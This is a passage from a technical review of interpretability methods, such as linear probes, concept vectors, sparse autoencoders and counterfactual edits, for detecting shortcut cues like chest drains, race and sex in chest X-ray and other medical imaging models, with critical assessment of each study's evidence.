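A failed probe is more informative than a successful one. If drains generally raised the disease score, the score would partly separate images with drains from images without them. The score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, so a well-trained probe on that layer should do at least as well. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compares probing to "a diagnostic test that has 100% sensitivity but unknown specificity". In other words, a probe won't miss a cue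 that the model relies on, but nobody knows how often it will detect one that the model doesn't use. The claim of 100% sensitivity is safe only for the last layer, because later layers can combine an earlier layer's activations in ways that a linear probe can't.

### Race and sex in disease models

The best evidence on how to interpret probes comes from research on patients' race and sex. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists generally believe to be impossible. The networks reached an AUC of about 0.98 on CheXpert and at least 0.91 on X-rays from collections they had not trained on. A model given each patient's age, sex, diseases and body build, but not the X-ray, reached only 0.65.

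The information was diffuse. In most cases the networks did nearly as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. They also did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Covering the regions that saliency maps marked lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above.

These networks were trained to recognize race, so their success shows only that X-rays contain the information. Gichoya and colleagues also took networks trained to detect disease, froze them and predicted race from their activations. They concluded that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" in ways that affect patients. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they inferred it from their own results and the performance gaps between racial groups reported in earlier studies.

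Glocker and colleagues repeated the probing experiment on the same patients, but added networks that could not have learned about race from detecting disease in a mixed population. One was trained only on X-rays of White patients, one was trained only on everyday photographs, and one was untrained, with random weights. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each racial group of CheXpert patients from the other two.

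| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe did as well on the photograph network as on the disease network. An AUC of 0.78 is therefore no evidence of what the disease network learned from its training, let alone of what its predictions depend on. Probes for sex gave the same result, with AUCs above 0.90 for both networks.

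Probes for chest drains need the same comparisons. A drain appears on an X-ray as a bright, continuous line, and a network trained on photographs may well respond to such lines. If a drain probe works equally well on that network, its success on a pneumothorax classifier is not evidence that the classifier uses drains as a shortcut.

Glocker and colleagues then looked for signs of actual reliance. They trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together and examined the main directions in which its activations varied. The first direction mostly separated the sexes, the second separated disease from no disease, and the third and fourth separated racial groups. These directions are at right angles by construction, so the network largely encoded the three kinds of information separately, like the drain and the pneumothorax in the two-activation example. In the ordinary disease network,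 the main directions did not clearly separate patients by race or sex.

This doesn't rule out that the disease network uses race. After Glocker and colleagues balanced the CheXpert test set for age, race and disease rates, the network still detected a smaller share of pleural effusions in Black patients (72%) than in White (78%) or Asian patients (80%). They also found some statistical association between race and the network's outputs. They report no strong evidence that the network used race, but add that their visual method could miss a weak link.

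Other researchers give encoding more weight. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* also describes reading age, race and sex from frozen disease models, and argues that this encoding leads to performance gaps between groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes checking this by measuring whether stronger encoding of an attribute goes with less fair predictions. Such a correlation is better evidence than a single successful probe, though anything that affects both encoding and fairness could also produce it.

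### Removing the information and measuring the loss

A more direct approach is to delete an attribute from the activations and measure how much worse the predictions become. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,440 combinations of 24 patient attributes, 10 findings and six frozen foundation models, using 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images.

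For each attribute, they estimated the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from it and subtracted that part. They trained one linear classifier for the finding on the original activations and another on what remained, then compared the two:

**Dependence = AUC with the original activations − AUC after removing the attribute**

| Attribute | AUC of a probe for the attribute | Average dependence |
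|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The probe detected sex far more accurately than heart failure, but removing heart failure did much more damage. In general, how strongly the models encoded an attribute was a poor guide to how much they depended on it. The odds ratio, which measures how strongly an attribute and a finding are associated in the patients, was a better guide, and its size explained about half of the variation in dependence. Among the yes-or-no attributes, adding encoding strength explained less than one additional percentage point of that variation.

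This result suggests that a classifier tends to use a cue when the cue helps predict the label, which fits what Zech and colleagues found when they varied pneumonia rates at two hospitals. A drain is much more closely tied to pneumothorax than sex is to most findings, so the low figure for sex does not suggest a low one for drains. Kim and colleagues did not test drains. They included "support devices" among the findings they predicted, not the attributes they removed.

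Their measure may also understate how much an existing classifier relies on the attribute, because they trained a new classifier after each removal. A new classifier can switch to other features that carry similar information, so the loss shows only how much a classifier needs the attribute. To test an existing classifier for reliance on drains, one would remove the drain information and leave the classifier's weights unchanged.

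The removal was also incomplete, because a small nonlinear network could still predict sex from the remaining activations with an AUC of 0.97, and race with an AUC of 0.91. A linear classifier can't use the remaining information, but a model retrained end to end might.

Kim and colleagues also compared dependence on race with gaps in performance. The AUC gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups averaged 0.069, dozens of times larger than the loss from removing race. Removing race left the gap almost unchanged. A more likely explanation is that groups differed in how common each finding was and how it looked.

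### Probing layer by layer

A network processes an image in stages, and researchers can attach a probe to each stage. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh used such probes to look for traces of shortcuts they had planted. Their probes predict the disease, unlike the probes for race and sex, which predict the cue. They infer the shortcut from how confident the disease predictions become.

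They trained networks on 2,914 CheXpert images, half with pneumothorax and half with no finding. In some training sets every pneumothorax image carried a planted cue. The diffuse cue was faint random noise over all the pixels, in imitation of a scanner. The localised cue was a small square, in imitation of a tag or device, which appeared either in a fixed place or in a random one. After training, the researchers froze each network, fitted the probes and calculated:

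C = Σ | f(x) − 0.5 |

Here f(x) is a probe's probability of pneumothorax for image x, and the sum runs over the test images. A probability of 0.5 adds nothing, while 0.9 and 0.1 both add 0.4. The idea is that a real pneumothorax is hard to detect, so a network that becomes highly confident early on has probably found something easier to detect.

Overconfidence, measured relative to a network trained on clean images, appeared in the earliest layers for the noise and mainly in the later layers for the squares. Boland and colleagues saw similar patterns with other network designs and with photographs of skin.

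They also had good evidence that the networks relied on the cues. In a test set where the cue was equally common in both classes, they compared the share of pneumothoraces that a network found when the cue was present, as in training, with the share it found when the cue was absent. The difference was 1.00 for the noise and the fixed square, so the networks found every pneumothorax with the cue and none without it. For the randomly placed square, the difference was 0.99.

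The clean network, used as a control, showed a difference of only 0.02 for each square but 0.13 for the noise, although it had never trained on noise. The noise probably hides useful texture, so part of its effect does not come from a shortcut.

The experiment supports a link between the kind of cue and the depth at which confidence rises, at least for cues that predict the label perfectly. The method is harder to use in an audit, because Boland and colleagues judged overconfidence by comparison with a matching network trained on clean data, which an auditor seldom has. An auditor also couldn't tell from a rise in confidence which cue caused it.

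### Seventeen probes on MedCLIP

Pedersen and colleagues tried the method on natural shortcuts. They attached a probe to each of the 16 blocks of MedCLIP's image network and one more to its final output, then trained all 17 to predict disease. They did this separately for pneumothorax in NIH-CXR14, pneumothorax in PadChest, and enlarged hearts in PadChest.

Pedersen and colleagues divided the NIH-CXR14 test images into four groups, according to whether they had pneumothorax and whether they had a drain. Average confidence stayed low and steady in every group until block 13. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.5, in the two groups with pneumothorax, and stayed below 0.25 in the two without it. They interpret the late rise as a sign of a localised shortcut, since the planted squares had also raised confidence in the later layers.

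The curves fit that interpretation, but they would look much the same if MedCLIP had detected the disease itself. The main split was between patients with and without a pneumothorax, and one would expect a subtle lung edge to emerge in late layers. There was no control model to show what the curve looks like without a shortcut.

Among the patients without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain. If the probe relied on drains, it should give these patients a higher probability of pneumothorax. But the confidence measure doesn't show whether a probability was above or below 0.5, so an average of 0.2 could mean that most probabilities were near 0.7 or that most were near 0.3. Reporting the probabilities would have shown whether they were higher for patients with a drain.

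The small gap in AUC between X-rays with and without drains also does not settle whether the final probe relies on drains. The probe is in effect a pneumothorax classifier, so researchers could test this by editing drains into its test images and measuring how its output changes.

In the PadChest results, the curves for enlarged hearts were nearly the same for the two makes of scanner. This is expected, because about 9% of the training images from each make showed an enlarged heart, so the scanner was of little use as a shortcut. Pneumothorax was about eight times as common in training images from the Philips scanners as in those from the other make, and here confidence jumped as early as block 3, which resembles the result for the planted noise. However, the test set held only four pneumothoraces from the other make, and the cue could equally be the "R" marker on that make's images.

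### From a direction to a measure of reliance

A probe's weights define a direction in activation space. A researcher can train a linear classifier to separate images with drains from images without them, then scale its weights to length 1 to get a concept vector v for "drain". Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a 2018 method, uses such vectors to measure how a prediction responds to a concept.

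The central quantity is the directional derivative. If F is the disease score as a function of the activations a, it is:

D = ∇F(a) · v = Σᵢ (∂F / ∂aᵢ) vᵢ

The directional derivative D measures how fast the disease score rises as the activations move in the drain direction. In the two-activation example, the drain vector is (1, −1)/√2 and the disease score is a₁ + a₂, so D = (1 − 1)/√2 = 0. The probe detected every drain, but D correctly shows that drains don't affect the score. If the score were 2a₁ + a₂, D would be (2 − 1)/√2, or about 0.71, and adding a drain would raise the score. In earlier layers the derivative varies from image to image, so researchers combine it over many images.

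The derivative measures something much closer to reliance than a probe's AUC does. But like an input gradient, it can miss the effect of a drain that has already pushed the score to its maximum.

The vector may also represent something other than the drain. Suppose the example images with drains mostly show a pneumothorax and those without drains mostly don't. The vector will then point partly toward pneumothorax, and any competent classifier will have a positive derivative along it. The tool would report that a control model relies on drains even though it uses only the lungs. Choosing all the example images from patients with a pneumothorax would reduce this problem, and existing drain labels make that possible.

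Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe a subtler error. A classifier can separate the examples well even though its vector doesn't point in the direction in which the concept changes the activations. For example, a drain might raise the first activation and leave the second alone, while random variation between images moves both up and down together. The best drain classifier then subtracts the second activation from the first, because this cancels the random variation. If the disease score depends only on the second activation and rises with it, the derivative along the classifier's vector is negative, so the tool reports that drains lower the score when they have no effect on it. In this example, the difference between the average activations with and without a drain would give the right direction.

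### Ranking thousands of concepts

TCAV requires someone to think of the drain and collect examples of it. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, by Janizek, Lateef and colleagues, describes a way to test thousands of concepts without collecting examples for any of them. The models under test take in images and text and answer in words. Visual Concept Ranking (VCR) has four steps:

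1. A second model, OpenCLIP, scores how well each image matches each word on a long list, such as the 10,000 or 20,000 most common English words.
2. For each word, a linear model learns to predict these scores from the activations of the model under test. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept vector.
3. VCR calculates the directional derivative of the log-probability of an answer, such as "malignant", along each vector and averages it over the images.
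4. The whole process runs again on random resamples of the images. VCR keeps the concepts whose average derivative differs significantly from zero after a strict correction for the number of words tested.

Ranking 20,000 words took at most about 90 seconds on one graphics card. The significance test is weaker than it sounds because all the resamples come from the same few hundred images, so running more of them will make almost any concept significant. The test shows that a concept's effect keeps the same sign, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is.

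Janizek and colleagues first tried VCR on simple drawings, for which they could measure the right answer. They made eight pairs of features, such as red and green or square and circle, and trained copies of the model OpenFlamingo-4B on sets of 400 images in which the features predicted the label to different degrees. They measured how much a model relied on a feature by comparing its average output on images with and without that feature, in a test set that balanced everything else.

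VCR's scores correlated moderately with the measured effects (r = 0.53 overall, and above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs). It failed on the other two pairs, left versus right and top versus bottom. VCR would therefore probably miss a shortcut like the shoulder position that DeGrave and colleagues found in COVID-19 detectors, while a saliency map might show it. VCR should be better than a saliency map at detecting a shortcut based on image brightness.

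For two of the pairs, the words the researchers had expected were not significant, so they chose words from the top results instead, using "loops" for empty shapes and "cube" for solid ones. They could do this because they knew what was in the drawings. An auditor who finds "loops" near the top of a list has to work out what it refers to.

Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from the lungs alone, and an auditor tests it on images from a hospital where a certain marker usually accompanies pneumonia. A method that only correlates image features with the model's answers will wrongly identify the marker as a feature the model uses. The same would happen with chest drains in almost any collection of pneumothorax images.

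To test this, Janizek and colleagues trained models on drawings in which one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second appeared in 10% of the positive images and 90% of the negative ones. They reversed the second feature's link to the label in the audit images, where it appeared in 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives. They trained ten models for each of six feature pairs, leaving out the position pairs. VCR gave the second feature the expected negative sign in 92% of the 60 models, compared with 18% for a method that used only correlations. Both methods nearly always got the first feature right.

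This is strong evidence that looking inside the model helps when the audit images differ from the training images. When the two sets were similar, the simpler correlational method did slightly better. The result doesn't provide a false alarm rate. The first feature was enough to predict every label, so some models may have ignored the second. For those models the right answer was zero, but the scoring counted any negative sign as correct.

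### "Wiring" and purple dots

Janizek and colleagues found the "wiring" concept in a chest X-ray experiment that supplemented their main study. They gave 200 normal and 200 abnormal CheXpert images to OpenFlamingo-4B and ranked about 10,000 words over 25 random splits of the data. They identified the concept's meaning from the images that best matched the word, all of which showed medical devices.

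The result is plausible, but the researchers didn't confirm it by adding or removing wires. The example images are also weaker support than they seem, because the researchers chose them by OpenCLIP's scores. They show what OpenCLIP associates with "wiring", which may differ from what the vector inside OpenFlamingo responds to. Abnormal X-rays also contain more wires than normal ones, so the vector could partly represent illness in general.

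For photographs of skin, the researchers did carry out that last step. VCR had ranked "tattoo" and "purpura", a purple rash, among the concepts that made another version of OpenFlamingo more likely to answer "malignant". The matching images showed the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a spot before a biopsy, not tattoos or purpura. VCR's results also suggested that when the prompt included worked examples, the ink would still affect the model's answers for darker skin but not for lighter skin.

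The researchers then added purple dots to generated pictures of healthy skin, and the model's outputs changed as VCR had predicted. An equivalent test for "wiring" would add heart-monitor leads to normal X-rays. Janizek and colleagues describe VCR as a way to generate hypotheses that people must then check. VCR also requires access to a model's internal gradients, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial model that returns only its outputs.

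### Finding and locating cues with concept vectors

Pahde and colleagues use concept vectors in a longer procedure that doesn't require naming the cue in advance. They first look for unusual behavior with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward through the network to assign each neuron and pixel a share of the credit for a prediction. Software then groups images with similar patterns of credit, or neurons that receive credit on the same images. A person inspects the groups that stand out and decides whether they reflect a shortcut or a legitimate but rare sign of disease.

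A few images from a suspicious group are enough to fit a first concept vector h. The method then scores every image in the collection:

s = h · a(x)

A person checks the images with the highest scores, corrects the labels and fits the vector again. They can repeat these steps until the labels stop improving.

The chest X-ray test used classifiers trained on CheXpert to detect enlarged hearts. One shortcut was natural: pacemakers, which are more common in patients with enlarged hearts. The other was planted by brightening some images of enlarged hearts. The brightness didn't stand out when the researchers grouped neurons, but they found it easily when they grouped images. Across their datasets, they detected each cue they studied with at least one method. This is encouraging for detecting diffuse shortcuts, but the researchers knew which cues to look for, and an auditor would not know which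 grouping to trust.

Concept vectors were generally better than the best single neuron at ranking images with a cue above images without it. Vectors from layers near the output could pick out pacemakers, while those from early layers failed. Some of the highest-scoring images in the supposedly pacemaker-free group did contain a pacemaker, so the method can also help fill in missing labels.

To locate a cue, Pahde and colleagues multiply each activation by the matching entry of the concept vector and propagate the products back to the pixels. This gives a saliency map for the cue, which they can convert into an outline. They show an example for a pacemaker but measured accuracy only on other kinds of image, using a timestamp added to pictures of the digestive tract and a dark circle added around photographs of skin. Middle layers worked best for locating the timestamp, and earlier layers for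 the circle. The outlines overlapped poorly with the circle because the networks responded mainly to its edge.

The best layer for locating a cue was not always the best for finding images that contained it. The researchers could compare layers against the right answer because the mark was planted. An auditor looking for an unknown cue has no such reference and could easily choose a layer that doesn't reveal it.

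A high score indicates that the network encodes the presence of a pacemaker, and the map shows where in the image it is, but neither calculation uses the disease prediction. Pahde and colleagues mention a follow-up test in which researchers use an outline of the cue to cut it out of one image, paste it into others and measure how much the prediction changes.

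## Sparse autoencoders and other learned dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions in activation space, using only a model's activations. A person or a language model then looks through the dictionary for directions that represent a shortcut. Building a concept vector usually requires someone to name a cue or collect examples of it. Training an SAE doesn't, so the dictionary might include a cue that nobody had thought to test.

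### Learning the directions

Suppose one layer of a frozen X-ray model describes a small patch of the image with n numbers, x. The SAE, a separate small network, has an encoder that turns x into m feature values, f, and a decoder that tries to rebuild x from them:

f = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt activations are a weighted sum of at most k directions, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to make the squared distance between the original and the copy as small as possible:

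L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The training uses no labels. The dictionary usually has far more features than x has numbers, so without a limit on active features, the SAE could copy x perfectly using arbitrary directions. The limit forces it to use directions that account for a lot of the activations in many patches. Researchers hope these directions correspond to things in the image, such as the edge of a rib or a tube.

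Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, used a variant called a Matryoshka SAE. They trained it on MAIRA-2, a model that writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report. The variant rebuilds x several times, from the first m₁ features, then from the first m₂, and so on up to the whole dictionary, and adds up the errors:

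L = Σⱼ ‖x − x̂(first mⱼ features)‖² + a term that discourages unused features

The earliest features must produce a rough reconstruction on their own, so they tend to capture broad patterns and leave the details to later features. This is meant to stop one concept from splitting into many near-duplicate features.

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that a dictionary's features mean anything. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), Wesp, Holland and colleagues trained dictionaries on the activations of three networks for 909,873 CT and MRI images. The networks were BiomedParse, which had learned from medical images, DINOv3, which had learned from general ones, and a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. The dictionaries accounted for 59% to 92% of the variation in the random network's activations, compared with 65% to 84% for DINOv3.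 But features from the random network's dictionaries identified anatomy with an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65, while those from the best dictionaries for the two trained networks reached about 0.82 and 0.85.

### Naming the features

A newly learned feature is a direction in the model's activation space, with no description attached. To describe it, researchers collect the images that activate it most and look for what those images have in common. If they all show the same strip of burned-in text, for example, the description should mention the text, even if nobody had thought to look for it. Large dictionaries have too many features for people to inspect, so a language model usually writes the descriptions.

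Bouzid and colleagues did this for nearly all of the 16,384 features in their MAIRA-2 dictionary. They gave GPT-4o examples that strongly activated a feature and examples that did not, and asked it to describe the difference. They then tested each description by having the language model use it to predict which of about 200 new examples would activate the feature. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted activations that were real with the share of real activations that were predicted. Guessing gives an F1 of about 0.5.

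Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. Two of the best represented the placement or removal of chest tubes (0.96) and the word "however" in a report (0.93).

The naming method may partly explain the low scores. The researchers gave GPT-4o only the text that accompanied each example, not the X-ray, because they doubted that it could read X-rays reliably. A feature for chest tubes is easy to name this way, since radiologists mention tubes in their reports. They don't write about scanner noise or the border of the image, so a feature for either would probably get a wrong description and a low score. Shortcuts that nobody has thought of could well be among the features this method fails to explain.

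Wesp and colleagues gave their language model, MedGemma, the images as well. They then had a separate run of the model pick the right description from five for each of the 100 most coherent features in each trained network's dictionary. It succeeded for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features, where guessing would get about 20. The test was fairly easy because the wrong answers described randomly chosen features, many of which presumably concerned another part of the body or another type of scan. The dataset also covered only normal anatomy, so the study can't show how well such dictionaries separate a disease from its treatment.

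Named features can carry a lot of clinical information. In *An X-ray is worth 15 features*, Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary on a chest X-ray encoder and used the descriptions of its features to write radiology reports. On measures of clinical content, the reports scored 92.1% as high as MAIRA-1's and 89.9% as high as MAIRA-2's. But those measures assess only whether a report mentions the right findings, so a system that reported a pneumothorax whenever a tube feature was active would often be right.

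The cues a dictionary can reveal may also depend on which layer it is trained on. *How BiomedCLIP Builds Its Understanding of Chest X-Rays, Layer by Layer* uses RDX, a different unsupervised method that compares the activations of neighboring layers. On 2,500 chest X-rays, BiomedCLIP's early layers organized the images by brightness, orientation and type of hardware, while disease-related concepts emerged around layers 8 and 9. An auditor who trained a dictionary only on a late layer might therefore miss a brightness feature that would have been obvious in an earlier one.

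### Goodfire's experiment with chest drains

Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested whether a language model could pick a natural shortcut out of a dictionary and whether its choices were good enough to correct a classifier. Their pneumothorax classifier was a single linear layer on RAD-DINO, the frozen chest X-ray network. They trained it on their 1,152 CheXpert images, one per patient, in which a drain predicted pneumothorax perfectly.

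The procedure had five steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's output, which describes each patch of an X-ray with 768 numbers. At most 64 features could be active at once.
2. They kept the 120 features whose highest activation in an image best separated the pneumothorax images from the others in the training set.
3. For each of these features, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 saw the five training images that activated it most, with the active patches highlighted. The model ran with two sets of instructions. As a "tube agent", it scored how specifically the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. As a "spurious agent", it scored how clearly the feature marked something that was not evidence of pneumothorax.
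4. They kept the features with a score of at least 8 out of 10 and used them to rank a second set of 600 images. Among the patients with pneumothorax, and separately among those without, they compared the 40% of images with the most active features to the 40% with the least active. The average difference in RAD-DINO's activations gave one direction, and the main ways in which the differences varied gave more.
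5. They trained the classifier again with a penalty for being sensitive to those directions.

For a linear classifier with weights w and a single direction v, the simplest version of the penalty is:

**Total loss = classification error + λ(w · v)²**

Here w · v is the directional derivative of the disease score along v, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If v represents the drain, a strong penalty pushes the drain's effect on the score toward zero. RAD-DINO can still encode drains, because the penalty affects only the layer that reads its activations.

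The tube agent's scores yielded a list of 24 features and the spurious agent's scores a list of 38, with 18 features on both. Both lists included features for chest drains. The spurious agent's list also had features for ECG leads near the shoulders, the top border of the image with its portable-scan text and side markers, and the black strip along the bottom.

Fel and colleagues tested the classifiers on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain, and reported each classifier's accuracy on the group where it did worst. This was 33.3% without correction and 56.0% for the same kind of classifier trained on data in which drains did not predict pneumothorax. Penalizing a direction calculated from drain labels raised accuracy most of the way to 56.0%. Penalizing directions from the agents' features matched or exceeded 56.0% in several versions of the method.

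This is good evidence that the agents' features included the drain shortcut. Making the classifier less sensitive to the resulting directions improved its accuracy on the patients for whom the drain was misleading. Sets of eight directions worked better than a single direction. Both agents' sets contained almost all of the direction calculated from the drain labels (an overlap of 0.98, where 1 is complete).

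### How much the agents found unaided

The test groups are too small to show that the agents' directions did better than balanced training. Each group has 25 images, so one image changes its accuracy by four percentage points, and 56% is 14 correct answers. The true accuracy behind that 56% could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 73%. Averaging over three training runs doesn't help much, because the test patients stay the same. Fel and colleagues also tried several forms of the penalty with each agent, so one or two of those forms could have beaten 56% by luck.

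None of these classifiers was good at detecting pneumothorax without the shortcut. Random guessing would average about 40% in the worst of four groups this size. A classifier that relied only on drains would score 0% in two of the groups, so the uncorrected classifier must have used something else as well, unless some of the drain labels were wrong. They may have been, because an automatic detector produced them.

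Both agents also had hints in their instructions. The tube agent's instructions stated that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a chest drain, so its success shows only that a language model can recognize a drain when its instructions mention one. The spurious agent's instructions did not mention drains, which put it closer to the position of an auditor who doesn't know the answer. However, they explained that the study was about shortcut learning in a pneumothorax classifier and gave examples of spurious features, including medical devices and hardware, image borders, burned-in text, and signs of how the image was taken. The drains, leads, text and borders it picked out all fit that list, so the result is weaker evidence about whether it would notice a kind of cue that wasn't listed.

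Fel and colleagues also used drain labels in two other places. They balanced the 600 images in step 4 so that half of the patients with pneumothorax had no drain. If all of those patients had had one, comparing the images in which the drain features were most and least active would have contrasted obvious drains with faint ones. They also chose the number of directions and the strength of the penalty by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Both steps require knowing who has a drain, and an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut would not have that information.

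The paper reports no control with randomly chosen features, so it is unclear how much the agents' judgment contributed. The 120 candidates were already the features that best separated the two classes, and the drain separated the classes perfectly, so 24 candidates chosen at random might also have produced useful directions. This is more plausible because the two agents chose rather different lists, yet their directions overlapped almost equally with the drain direction (0.982 and 0.983).

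They also did not count missed cues. The agents never saw the other 12,168 features, and a shortcut spread thinly over many features might not have made the top 120. The two lists allow a rough estimate for drains. If the tube agent's 24 features are taken as correct, the less informed spurious agent found 18 of them, or 75%. However, both agents were the same language model looking at the same images, so they probably made some of the same mistakes. For the spurious agent's other 20 features, no one edited the leads, text or borders to test whether the classifier used them.

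A more basic limit on using this procedure as an audit is that its first three steps depend on RAD-DINO, the images and their labels, but not on the pneumothorax classifier. If an auditor applied these steps to a reliant classifier and a control classifier that both used RAD-DINO, with the same images, the agents would receive the same 120 features for both. A tool that reported the agents' picks would therefore have a false alarm rate as high as its hit rate.

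### Ranking features by whether they change the prediction

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, give a simple example of why the most active feature may not matter. They trained a classifier to tell freight cars from passenger cars in photographs. The dictionary feature that dominated these photographs represented trains in general, which appear in both classes, so it doesn't explain how the classifier separates them. Similarly, a feature for ribs could be among the most active on every chest X-ray without affecting a diagnosis.

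Their method, DiDAE, ranks features by how often editing them changes the classifier's answer. It starts by approximating the classifier with a linear formula over the dictionary's features. If aᵢ holds the feature values for image i and yᵢ is the classifier's preference for one class over the other, it looks for weights β and a constant b that minimize:

(1/N) × Σᵢ (β · aᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ × Σₖ |βₖ|

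The last term penalizes nonzero weights, so most weights end up at zero. The features with nonzero weights are the candidates. For each image, DiDAE sets one candidate to its highest or lowest value in a validation set, whichever should push the classifier toward the other class.

DiDAE uses a quick calculation to rule out edits that are too weak. If the approximate score is P and one unit of the feature changes it by g, the feature has to move by −P/g to reach the boundary between the classes. With a score of 2 and an effect of −0.5 per unit, the feature has to rise by 4. The edit passes if the limit based on the validation images is a rise of 6, but DiDAE skips it if the limit is 3.

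An image generator then produces the edited version of each image that passed, and the real classifier labels it. An edit counts as a verified flip only if the classifier's prediction changes and the feature's value, measured again in the new image, has moved in the intended direction. The method ranks features by their number of verified flips, highest first.

This last check changed the ranking considerably in a test with fireboats and lifeboats. Bender and colleagues had selected the training photographs so that a jet of water distinguished the fireboats from the lifeboats. The linear approximation predicted that 444 edits to the water-jet feature would change the answer, and 92 did so while moving the feature as intended. A feature with the automatic label "hertfordshire" ranked second in the approximation, with 309 predicted changes, but only 4 passed the check.

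The method also ranked known shortcuts near the top in three other tests. The table shows the classifier's accuracy, averaged over groups, before and after retraining on images edited to change the shortcut but not the label.

| Task | Shortcut | Result of the ranking | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images of numbers | A second number that accompanied the target number | The target and the second number came first and second; nothing else scored | 74% → 87% |
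| Crocodile or lizard | The background | Two edits to the animal came first, followed by three to the background | 57% → 64% |
| Fireboat or lifeboat | A jet of water | The jet came first | 95.5% → 98.1% |
| Freight or passenger car | None planted; an earlier study had reported graffiti | A feature of the car body came first, then rail tracks, then graffiti | 96.4% → 97.2% |

The rail tracks were a new discovery, and interpreting them required the edited images. The feature was automatically labeled "tracks", but it represented a view straight down a receding track, often with no car in sight, and the classifier classified such an empty track as a freight car. In these photograph tests, the dictionary came from a different network than the freight-car and fireboat classifiers used, so an auditor could try the method without training a new dictionary for each model.

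The evidence is weaker than the phrase "verified flip" suggests, because measuring the feature again confirms that it changed but not that everything else stayed the same. Bender and colleagues say that the rail-track edits often rearranged the whole scene. Image editors for X-rays have the same problem. All four classifiers used at least one shortcut, so the tests don't give a false alarm rate. For the two tasks with vehicles, the first author decided which features counted as shortcuts.

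Bender and colleagues' one test with hospital data used pathology slides (microscope images of tissue) rather than X-rays. In the training slides, the hospital a slide came from perfectly predicted its tumor label. Retraining on edited slides removed about 35% of the classifier's remaining error on average, though the result varied a lot between runs. They did not run the ranking on the slides. Using it on a pneumothorax classifier would require a generator that can turn edited activations back into convincing X-rays. The drain features that Goodfire's agents picked out would be natural candidates.

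### Turning features up in MAIRA-2

Bouzid and colleagues also intervened on their features, but read the result in MAIRA-2's reports instead of in new images. They added a feature's direction dᵢ to the activations of every token, the units of text and image that the model processes:

x′ = x + α dᵢ

They set α to 10 to strengthen a concept and −10 to weaken it. A language model then compared the reports from before and after, and scored changes that matched the feature's description separately from all others.

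They used 7,906 X-ray studies and chose features with good descriptions, but unintended changes to the reports were more common than intended ones. Even for the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed only in the intended way. About 35% of reports did not change. When they turned up a feature for notifying doctors by telephone, one report gained a small pneumothorax and an effusion on the other side of the chest.

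Such side effects make this a poor test for shortcuts at present. If an auditor strengthened the chest-tube feature and MAIRA-2 began to report pneumothorax, that alone would not show that the model relies on the tube, because the telephone feature had a similar effect in that report. The auditor would have to show that strengthening the tube feature adds pneumothorax to reports more often than strengthening unrelated features does.

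### Separating cues that occur together

A dictionary can identify the drain as a shortcut only if it has a feature for the drain that doesn't also represent the disease, and the training loss doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier two-activation example, a pneumothorax adds (1, 1) to the activations and a drain adds (1, −1), so a patient with both has the activations (2, 0). If the dictionary's training data contain patients with only one of the two, it needs both directions to reconstruct every patient's activations. If every patient has both or neither, the activations are always (2, 0) or (0, 0). A single feature along (1, 0) then reconstructs them perfectly and uses one of the k allowed active features instead of two. Training would favor this combined feature, and a language model might reasonably describe it as either a drain or a pneumothorax.

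RAD-DINO's dictionary has an advantage here because it describes patches instead of whole images. Much of a drain lies in different patches from the lung edge, so the dictionary can learn separate features for the drain and the edge even if they always occur in the same patients. This helps only with localised shortcuts. If the pneumothorax images all came from one noisy scanner, every patch showing the edge of a collapsed lung would be noisy too, and the feature for the edge could include the noise.

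Bender and colleagues ran two controlled tests with known concepts. In one, each image contained about four of 1,000 possible three-digit numbers. When they switched off one SAE feature, exactly one number disappeared and the neighboring numbers stayed intact. This is close to the easiest possible case, because each number appeared in only 0.4% of the images and in many different combinations with other numbers.

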